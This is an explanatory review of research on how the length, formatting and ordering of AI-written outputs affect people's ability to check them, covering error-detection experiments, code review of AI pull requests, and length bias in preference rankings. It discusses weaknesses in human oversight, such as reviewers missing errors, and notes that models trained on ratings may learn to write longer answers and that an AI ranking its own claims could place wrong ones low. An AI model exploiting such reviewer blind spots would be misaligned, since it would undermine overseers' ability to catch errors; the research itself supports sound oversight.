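# How the structure of long AI outputs affects people's ability to check them

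## What checking a long output involves and how it is measured

AI systems now write research reports, code changes, mathematical proofs and records of their own actions that are too long for most people to read closely, but someone still has to decide whether they are fit to use. How well that person decides depends partly on the output's length, the order of its parts, its headings and summaries, and the links from its claims to their sources. Researchers measure the effects of these features by how long a check takes, what share of the errors people find, and how confident people are afterwards, and these measures often move in different directions.

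Suppose an engineer at a water utility receives an AI-written report on whether to replace the old mains in one district. The report makes 40 factual claims, drawn from about 25 documents, and she has half an hour to check it. At three minutes a claim, checking them all would take two hours, so she first chooses ten to check. For each one, she finds the right page in the right document and judges whether it supports the claim. She then decides whether to accept the report, send it back, or keep checking.

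Errors can slip through at every step. Suppose four of the 40 claims are wrong and the engineer never misjudges a claim she has looked at. If she picks her ten at random, she will find one of the four on average, and about 30% of the time she will find none. Because her judgement is already perfect, she can improve on this only by checking faster or choosing better which claims to check. Losses at the later steps multiply. If she finds the right page for 80% of the wrong claims she picks, and sees the problem in 80% of those, the share of errors she catches drops from 25% to 16%. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists the overseer's ability to notice the relevant cues as one of the preconditions of successful monitoring.

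A programmer reviewing a code change across 30 files follows the same steps, though the evidence may be a test run or another file that depends on a changed one.

### Lookup and inspection

"Checking" can mean two tasks that structure affects very differently. In a lookup, the reviewer already knows what she wants to find, such as the report's figure for cost per metre. If she reads 40 claims in order, she will get through about 20 on average before finding it. If the claims are sorted under eight clear headings, five to a heading, she can skip the claims under the other headings, so she reads only four or five headings and about three claims.

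Inspection means searching the output for errors without knowing how many there are or where they are. The eight headings don't reduce the reviewer's work here, because an error can be under any of them, and she now has to read the headings as well as the 40 claims. An inspector can safely skip parts of the output based on its structure only if the structure shows where the errors are, for example by separating out claims that a reliable program has already verified. Inspection does include lookups, because the reviewer has to find the evidence for each claim she picks, and a good link can shorten that step. But evidence that a format helps people find things faster doesn't show that it helps them find errors.

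A lookup also ends when the item turns up, whereas a reviewer inspecting for errors who has found three does not know whether there is a fourth. Attention also tends to fall along a list. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, among many harmless things. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, and reports that trained radiologists and security officers also miss more when targets are rare. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence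 Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons: people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching too soon.

These experiments used pictures, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for a 40-claim report. Still, a reviewer of mostly correct AI output is in a similar position, and both mechanisms could plausibly affect how people check text. If they do, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as AI systems made fewer of them. Remedies have been hard to find. One research group tried several, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but detection improved only with short periods in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, which also increased false alarms.

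Omissions are even harder to check for, because a reviewer who chooses what to check from the claims on the page will never choose a missing one. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that a clinician must recognise what is absent to spot an omission.

### Hits, false alarms and caution

Experimenters need to know where the errors are to score an inspection, so they plant them (seeded errors) or use material with known answers. The hit rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer reports as errors. The two rates have to be read together, because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

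Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. Imagine that every claim strikes the reviewer as suspicious to some degree, and that wrong claims strike her as more suspicious on average. Plotted by suspicion, the correct claims form one bell curve and the wrong claims another, further along. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

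$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.8) is 0.84 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64. The reviewer flags every claim that seems suspicious enough, and the criterion *c* measures that threshold. It equals minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. When a flag counts as the positive response, a higher *c* means the reviewer needs more evidence before she flags a claim.

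Now let two reviewers check 110 claims, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged, of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct claims flagged, of 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Criterion *c* | 0 | 0.82 |
| Claims judged correctly | 80% | 91% |

A and B tell wrong claims from correct ones almost equally well, but A objects on much weaker grounds. Accuracy alone makes B look clearly better, but a person who flagged nothing would also get 91% of the claims right, because errors are rare. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If it takes five minutes to settle each flag on a correct claim, A's 15 extra false alarms take 75 minutes, and A catches three more real errors. That time is well worth spending to catch wrong drug doses, but not spelling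 mistakes.

With only ten seeded errors, *d′* is also a coarse measure. If B had found one more error, her *d′* would have been 1.90, so the gap of 0.04 between the two reviewers is not meaningful. An experiment with ten seeded errors therefore needs many reviewers to distinguish between formats. The formula fails when a reviewer catches all ten, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

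If headings or highlights raise the hit rate, reviewers may be seeing errors better, or they may only have become more suspicious, which a warning at the top of the page might also achieve. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) analysed the decisions of 290 people who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some got AI help in exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor *d′* differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have found the designs equivalent. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present, while those who explored the evidence without one kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI help. The exploring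 group was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds a decision against 28.9 for the plain recommendation. Prior knowledge was associated with better discrimination but did not prevent the shift in criterion. The task was a word puzzle with 20 trials per person, which is very different from checking a research report.

AI reviewers can also start rejecting more correct work while still catching nearly all the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught at least 99% of the errors under every condition, but as the accompanying account of the work became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. This result isn't evidence about people, but it shows why hit rates should be reported together with false-alarm rates.

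Confidence is the reviewer's estimate of how likely she is to be right. Experimenters usually collect it as a rating after each verdict or at the end. It is useful when it tracks accuracy, but a format can raise confidence without raising any other measure.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output or advice when it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes it as people relying on automated outputs so heavily that they fail to detect erroneous or unfair ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to detecting such outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice, separating a person's general readiness to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. A greater readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person,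 so a high acceptance rate does not prove overreliance. Identifying overreliance requires knowing how often the same people accept wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones.

### How many errors people miss

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues that gives a baseline for error checking. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit a draft before sending it, and an error counted as caught if the edit removed it. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. Each erroneous draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and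 75% that they were safe to use.

The doctors were checking short texts in their own field, and more than a fifth of the texts were faulty, so neither great length nor rare errors made the task hard. The sample is small, with only four errors. The miss rate also doesn't show why the doctors missed errors. A hit rate of one third with false alarms on 5% of correct drafts would give a *d′* of about 1.2, which describes doctors who can tell good drafts from bad but rarely object. With false alarms on 25%, the *d′* would be about 0.2, close to guessing. In the first case, the doctors would need to lower their threshold for objecting, while in the second, a format that makes errors easier to see would help.

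Human review does much better in some settings. The clinical-notes review cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because a transcript has a definite right answer, which is what the speaker said. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt their burden was lighter.

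### How much review takes place

Outside the laboratory, people may not check AI output at all. Software has the best records of checking, because programmers submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues can review before they are added to the shared code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and 15.9% had a review in which a human took part.

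In projects with pull requests from both people and AI agents, the paper found that people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, which counts against the idea that human oversight collapses when AI writes the code. The form of review did differ. Among reviewed pull requests, humans alone handled 25% of those by people and 8% of those by agents, and about a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing test. True coverage may be higher, because a maintainer who reads and approves without commenting leaves no comment to count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source repositories for AI research and development, the human review rate for AI pull requests was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower than for others, but this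 gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor.

It is easier to show that reviewers have more to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

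It is much less certain whether more errors got through. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, did not rise as a share of all changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Nobody deliberately planted errors at the company, so the share that reviewers caught (the hit rate) cannot be calculated. The data also come from a single firm that is unusually keen on AI.

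Each AI-written change does seem to take longer to review. At the same company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, with author, month and size held constant, though they went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, which did find 11.8% more rounds. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that using AI reviewers as well removes the difficulty of keeping up, but the evidence is correlational, and overloaded teams may simply be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

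Human verdicts matter beyond the output being checked because developers also train models on them. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is motivated by the concern that judges' limited attention and bias introduce systematic errors into this training data, especially when the model knows more than they do. Its open questions include whether judges do better with more time, which would mean fewer judgements, whether training should give more weight to confident judgements, and whether people with AI assistance ignore it or follow it uncritically. The institute expects human auditors of AI agents to face a stream of records that are nearly all fine, involving code they may never have seen before.

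## Length and formatting

An AI system could answer the water engineer's question with one word, "replace", or with a 40-page report. She could check the one-word answer only by redoing the analysis herself. If the report shows that it estimated the cost by multiplying 12 km of pipe by a price per metre, she can look up both figures and may find that the district has only 9 km. If the report gave only the total, it would contain the same error but not show where it came from.

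But longer reports take more attention, and the ten claims she has time to check make up a smaller share of the whole. Length may also affect how she judges the claims she never gets to, if she takes a long and thorough-looking report as a sign of competent work.

### How long current answers are

In a test of legal research, most AI models wrote longer answers than attorneys did to the same questions. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising US attorneys write 413 questions, each with a reference answer and criteria that a correct answer must meet. The researchers then gave the questions to 13 AI models that could search the web and case law. The attorneys' answers averaged 536 words, compared with about 2,320 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 990 for GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, wrote less than the attorneys. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would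 need just over two minutes to read an attorney's answer of average length and nearly ten to read one of Sonnet's, not including time spent checking sources.

Drozdov and colleagues read the answers to a small public sample of the questions and concluded that most of the extra length was structure and exposition. The models added section headings, recited background law and analyzed every element of a statute, including undisputed ones. Some of this exposes reasoning that a reviewer could test. But each undisputed element gives the reviewer another claim to read, and an error there is less likely to change the conclusion.

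The models that wrote more tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects the models' underlying ability rather than length itself, and GPT-5.5's results support that explanation. It wrote less than half as many words as Sonnet and got 40.0% of questions fully right, which is not significantly different from Sonnet's 38.5%. Sonnet earned 85.6% of the available marks on average, which implies that even its failed answers earned roughly three quarters of the marks on average. A typical failure is therefore a long answer that is mostly right but lacks something important, and a reviewer can read all 2,320 words without finding anything false.

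The benchmark did not test how well people check these answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which examined AI answers to scholarly questions, several experts complained that verbose answers made the relevant information harder to locate. Their complaints were about finding information and were not accompanied by a count of missed errors.

Readers can also miss information that an answer contains. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after they read an AI response to it. Most forms of pushback in the responses did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. The experiment varied how indirect the correction was and whether the response mixed it with agreement, so it does not show that length caused the problem.

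### Length and error detection

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people catch more errors in AI answers of some lengths than others. The researchers asked 24 professionals to judge 15 AI answers to questions from a critical-thinking test, such as whether a statement depends on a given assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis intact. They sorted the answers into thirds by length.

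When the AI's answer was wrong, people judged it to be wrong an estimated 25% of the time for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. These are hit rates, and the results for correct answers give the matching false-alarm rates. The table also shows the sensitivity *d′* calculated from the two rates.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (wrong answers rejected) | 25% | 54% | 31% |
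| 95% interval | 13–42% | 36–71% | 17–49% |
| False-alarm rate (correct answers rejected) | 29% | 19% | 21% |
| 95% interval | 15–47% | 12–28% | 7–46% |
| Sensitivity *d′* | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

At face value, people could not tell wrong short answers from correct ones at all, did moderately well with medium answers, and got worse again with long ones. But the evidence for this peak is weak. The seven wrong answers were spread over three length groups, so at least one group had no more than two, and a single easy question could change that group's hit rate a lot. Each question also had only one answer, at whatever length the model produced, so the errors in the medium group may simply have been more obvious. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but it had too few questions per group to separate difficulty from length with any confidence.

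The intervals are wide and overlap, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the groups as independent, puts the gap between medium and short answers at about 2.3 standard errors and the gap between medium and long answers at about 1.8. By the usual 5% standard, the first gap would be narrowly significant and the second would not. The evidence that answers can be too long is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can be too short.

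The answers in this study also ran only from 42 to 150 words, so even those counted as "long" were less than a third the length of the average attorney's answer in the legal benchmark. Friedman and colleagues point out that they did not vary length separately from reading time, so the difference could be due to the amount of text, the time spent on it or fatigue.

The kind of error matters too. Because the analysis contradicted the conclusion, a reviewer could catch the error by comparing the two. One participant said the breakdown "seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A wrong pipe length in the engineer's report would carry through to the total without contradicting anything on the page. Longer reasoning might help with the first kind of error but not the second, unless she also opens the records.

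### Length and confidence

Better evidence that length makes people more confident in AI answers comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw AI answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the experiment on length, 179 people rated answers to 40 questions each. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a nine-word statement of the answer and the model's confidence. The researchers rotated these versions across participants so that each question appeared about equally often in each version, which avoids the main weakness of the design by Friedman and colleagues.

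People were more confident with short explanations than with the bare statement, and more confident still with long ones, but they did not get better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and they found moderate evidence of no real difference. The experimenters had the model express high or low confidence regardless of whether it was right, which probably lowered both figures.

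Most participants lacked the knowledge to test the explanations' claims, and the researchers told those who rated trivia answers not to look anything up. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the AI's help, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. The result therefore applies best to a reviewer who is outside her field or has no time to open the sources, for whom a longer explanation mostly adds reassurance. A lawyer who reads the cited cases can check the extra text against them, which these participants could not do.

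AI reviewers may respond differently: in the restaurant-recommendation experiment, more detail made the models stricter.

### What people prefer

Researchers have much more data on which AI answers people like than on which errors they find. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The preferred answers averaged 192 words, and the others averaged 160. People also tended to prefer answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone.

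The formatted answers may also have been better, so these votes can't show that the formatting itself won people over. To isolate formatting, Zhang and colleagues removed a formatting feature from answers and asked AI judges to compare the versions with and without it. With ties split evenly, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. This is strong evidence of a bias in GPT-4 Turbo, but the test did not include people. In the observational data, people's votes leaned the same way as GPT-4's, though usually less strongly.

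More recent figures suggest that the preference for length extends to much larger differences. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of a chat application compared two answers during their own conversations. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more careful thinking, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Most of the conversations were everyday ones, and coding made up 12.4% of prompts, so people who have to check answers for their work may choose differently.

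Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* comes closer to measuring the effect on errors. Crowdworkers, experts and AI judges compared answers that contained deliberate flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too brief or had grammatical mistakes. The raters may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed them and still found a very short answer less useful. Only the first would be a failure of checking, and a preference rating doesn't show which happened. Either way, models trained on such ratings may learn to write longer answers.

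### How style control works

If voters favour long answers, a ranking based on their votes partly measures length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control for Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β, chosen so that the differences in strength best predict who wins:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

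Style control adds a term for each of four differences between the two answers, in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values and rescaled so that the features are comparable. Before rescaling, the value for length is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give that feature.

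The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together. It can separate them because the same model writes more than its rival in some contests and less in others. If models win more often in the contests where they write more, the regression attributes that advantage to length, and the strength estimates reflect what remains.

In the LMSYS regression, length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Between two equally strong models, one unit of the rescaled length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit for bold type raises it to about 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so much of the apparent preference for lists may have been a preference for length. The correction changed some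 models' ranks considerably, moving Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth.

An April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the regression and found similar results, with length still having the largest weight, at 0.238. But the effects vary with the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search, so in August 2025 the site returned to the uncorrected method for its search ranking while it studied why. In May 2026, it used the same kind of regression to correct two other biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the earlier part of the conversation.

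The weight on length may partly reflect real quality, so it doesn't measure how much length misleads people. LMSYS warns that length and quality can rise together, for example when a model shows its working on a reasoning problem. Style control would then remove some real quality along with the style. Randomly assigning people longer or shorter versions of the same answer would address this, and LMSYS named such trials as a next step in 2024.

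### Bullets and prose

Chatbot Arena's votes record only which answer people chose, so a preference for formatted text doesn't show whether people find more or fewer errors in it. People might like lists because they make lookup faster.

Bullet points could make an output easier or harder to check. Suppose an engineer's report states, "The mains date from 1962, so they have passed their 60-year design life and should be replaced." As bullets, this could become "Installed: 1962", "Design life: 60 years" and "Recommendation: replace". A reader can check each fact separately and is less likely to skip one. But the bullets drop the word "so", and with it the claim that age alone justifies replacement, which may be the weakest part of the argument.

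Direct evidence is missing on whether people check bullet points better than paragraphs. Friedman and colleagues list this contrast among the features that researchers have rarely examined, and their own experiment did not test it. A proper test would present the same claims and seeded errors in both layouts, at nearly equal length, and would record hits, false alarms, time and confidence. It would also need to score wrong facts separately from bad inferences, because bullets could help people find wrong facts while making bad inferences harder to find, leaving the overall hit rate unchanged.

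## The order in which parts are shown

The engineer could catch different errors in two versions of the report that contain the same 40 claims, in the same words, but in a different order. She has time to check ten claims. If she starts at the top and works down, she will check the first ten and never reach a wrong claim in thirty-fifth place.

Most research on order comes from code review. GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically by path, so a file's position depends on its name rather than on how much checking it needs. This lets researchers study whether reviewers treat early files differently from late ones.

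### Why position matters

Bacchelli (2022), citing earlier work with Baum and Schneider, reports that in more than half of reviews, reviewers began with the first file shown, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list. Later files get only the time and patience reviewers have left. Psychologists call the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence "attention decrement".

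*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) also suggests that reviewers may fill their working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, with the first files and have little left for the last. This should matter most for errors that span several parts. If claim 3 in the engineer's report gives the length of pipe as 9 km and claim 37 multiplies the price by 12 km, she can notice the conflict only if she still remembers claim 3. The paper cites an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli that linked working memory capacity to finding such scattered defects, and only weakly to finding others.

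Reviewers sometimes leave the default order. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, examined 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% the reviewer went back at least once to comment on a file higher up the list. But among these reviews, the more files a reviewer commented on, the more closely the comments followed alphabetical order. Bouraffa and colleagues suspect that people fall back on the default order when a review gets large. If so, position matters most in long outputs, which reviewers are also least able to check in full.

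### Swapping the first and last files

Fregnan and colleagues first used comments as a rough measure of attention. They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files shown later drew fewer comments, with a rank correlation of −0.20. The pattern held after they controlled for the number of lines changed, whether the file was a test, and how many people commented. Their model implies that the last file has roughly 29% lower odds of drawing any comment than a similar file shown first.

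Files that come early in the alphabet might get more comments because they contain more that deserves a comment, so comments alone aren't enough to conclude that reviewers miss more errors in later files. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in which they controlled where the errors were.

Researchers asked 106 developers to review a change to five short Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long, without telling them that it contained two deliberately planted bugs. One was a corner-case bug. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing "break", the instruction that ends one branch of a multi-way choice. Without it, the program calculated the UK shipping cost and then continued into the next branch, which doubled the result. For 56 of the developers, the corner-case bug was in the first file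 and the missing break was in the last. For the other 50, the researchers swapped these two files and renamed them to keep the list alphabetical.

| | Found when shown first | Found when shown last | Odds in last place relative to first (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-case bug | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.36 (0.17–0.80) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.69 (0.32–1.49) |

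The intervals are rough calculations from the counts. For the corner-case bug, the odds of detection were 64% lower in last place than in first. Odds are the chance of finding the bug divided by the chance of missing it, so the detection rate fell by less than 64%. For example, if reviewers find 60% of such bugs in first place, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Reducing them by 64% gives 0.54, which corresponds to a detection rate of 0.54/1.54, or about 35%. A 64% cut in the detection rate itself would leave about 22%.

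Later papers have confused odds with detection rates. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) says in one place that developers were "64% less likely" to detect defects in the last file, which overstates the loss. In another place, it says that bugs in the first file were "64% more likely" to be found. This also misreads the odds, but it happens to be close to the true difference in detection rates, since the first file's 61% is 69% higher than the last file's 36%.

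For the missing break, the difference was not statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that this bug takes less effort to find. An experienced programmer can recognize a missing break without understanding the rest of the code, whereas finding the corner-case bug requires comparing the code with the documentation. This explanation is plausible and would imply that position mainly affects errors that need slow, careful reading. But the experiment doesn't establish that position affects the two bugs differently. Participants found both bugs less often in last place, and the gap between the two effects is only about 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Position may affect detection of both bugs, but the effect on the missing break may be too small to detect with 106 people.

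Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09, which fits the idea that later files get less attention. Fregnan and colleagues did not report false alarms, so the results don't show whether participants were better at detecting problems or just more willing to object. The experiment also tested only the first and last positions in a five-file list.

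Most participants did not believe that position had affected them. When the researchers revealed the bugs and asked, 72.6% rejected such an effect for the corner-case bug and 76.4% for the missing break. A reviewer who feels equally sure about every part of an output may therefore have checked its beginning much better than its end.

### Position and later bugs in real projects

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in the history of real projects. They collected 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 projects. If the next pull request that changed a file included a bug fix to that file, they inferred that the earlier review had missed a bug. By this measure, the rate of missed bugs rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth.

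These rates are the share of later changes that counted as fixes, and the 756,814 cases cover only files that another pull request changed soon after the review. The rates therefore don't show that more than half of reviewed files had bugs. The researchers identified fixes by searching the descriptions of changes for words such as "bug", "fix", "error" and "crash". A later fix may repair a fault that long predates the earlier review, or respond to a new requirement. Bugs that nobody found are not counted.

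The link with position was also very weak. Files with a later fix had an average position of 8.95, against 8.58 for the others, a difference of 0.044 standard deviations. With so many cases, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, whatever its cause. Alphabetical order depends on directory names, so early and late files may be of different kinds. The researchers did not control for file complexity or how often each file changed. Pull request size is another likely confounder, because late positions exist only in large pull requests. The rate of later fixes varied much more with size than with position. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% for those with ten, and above 59% for those with more than 20. The result is compatible with a small position effect across real projects, but Fregnan and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence that position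 causes reviewers to miss bugs.

The paper's other main result is that each additional file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. At that rate, if 40% of files received a comment in a pull request with five files, about 21% would in one with 15. Reviewers would comment on about three files instead of two, but they would leave 12 without a comment instead of three.

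After adjusting for size, files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. Rahman and colleagues call this a gap between attention and effectiveness. It could equally arise because reviewers comment more on difficult files, which need more fixes later however well people review them. Either way, a format that produces more comments does not necessarily help people find more errors, and much of the research on alternative orders relies on comments.

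### What reviewers want from an order

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman and colleagues asked 1,355 developers how they go through a change with many files. They found that 42.4% followed the alphabetical order. Of those who rated that order, 10.2% thought it was optimal and 53.9% thought it was not. Some said that the file that explains the change might be halfway down, or that tests were far from the code they tested. Others had written a comment and then reached a later file that made it irrelevant. About 41% said they reordered files in their heads or with outside tools.

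The paper also reports that 63.9% were concerned that the order might make them miss bugs, but most of these people had answered "maybe". Among those who followed the alphabetical order, 42 said that file order had affected their ability to find bugs, 337 said maybe and 158 said no. Only about 8% said yes, both in this group and among those who didn't follow the order. Few participants in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment noticed an effect of position, so these answers are better evidence of frustration with the tools than of missed bugs.

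Developers who defended alphabetical order mostly valued knowing where a file would be and being able to jump back to it. Any order based on importance loses this benefit, because a reviewer can't guess where a file will be without knowing how the tool ranked it. A tool can provide both by keeping an alphabetical list at the side and presenting the files in another order. About two thirds of developers favoured being able to choose the order.

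### Largest, riskiest or most closely related first

The simplest alternative puts the files with the most changed lines first. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) tested this on 9,475 past reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a widely used programming tool. The average review covered about 15 files, and reviewers had commented on fewer than two of them. The researchers treated the commented files as the ones that needed attention and calculated where each order would have placed them.

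The main score is one divided by the position of the first file that received a review comment, averaged over all reviews. A review scores 1 if that file comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. Alphabetical order scored 0.538 and largest-first 0.560, a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. For files in the programming language Kotlin, the gain was larger, from 0.448 to 0.538.

The test was biased against the new order, since the original reviewers had seen the files alphabetically and so had probably commented more on the early ones. Alphabetical order scored higher than random order, which scored 0.491, though the alphabet has no obvious connection with which files need work. But larger changes also give reviewers more lines to comment on, so a high score for largest-first may not reflect a better use of their time. Bagirov and colleagues also examined 235 reviews in which people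 had commented on a file only in a later round, after apparently missing it at first. For these files, the two orders scored almost the same, 0.370 and 0.364. The researchers only replayed old comments, so no reviewer saw the new order and nobody measured whether it helped reviewers find more bugs.

A risk-first order starts with the parts most likely to be wrong, or those where an error would do the most harm. Bouraffa and colleagues summarise a trial by Olewicki and colleagues, who trained a model to predict which files would need comments or revisions and showed those first to 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers wrote 23% more comments than with the ordinary order. They also got better at identifying the files that needed work. Precision (the share of the files they picked that needed work) rose by 13%, and recall (the share of the files needing work that they picked) rose by 8%. This is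 more direct evidence than a replay because people used the new order, although a reviewer can identify a file that needs work without finding the bug in it.

If a ranking placed three of the four wrong claims in the top ten, the engineer would find three in her half hour, compared with an average of one if she picked claims at random. But if it put the fourth wrong claim thirty-fifth, she would never check it, whereas a random pick would have a 25% chance of including it. This is a particular danger when the AI model that wrote the report also ranks the claims, because it will probably give a low rank to a wrong claim that it assesses as correct. If she spent two or three of her ten checks on claims drawn at random from further down the list, she would have some chance of catching such errors and, over many reports, could see how often the ranking misses them.

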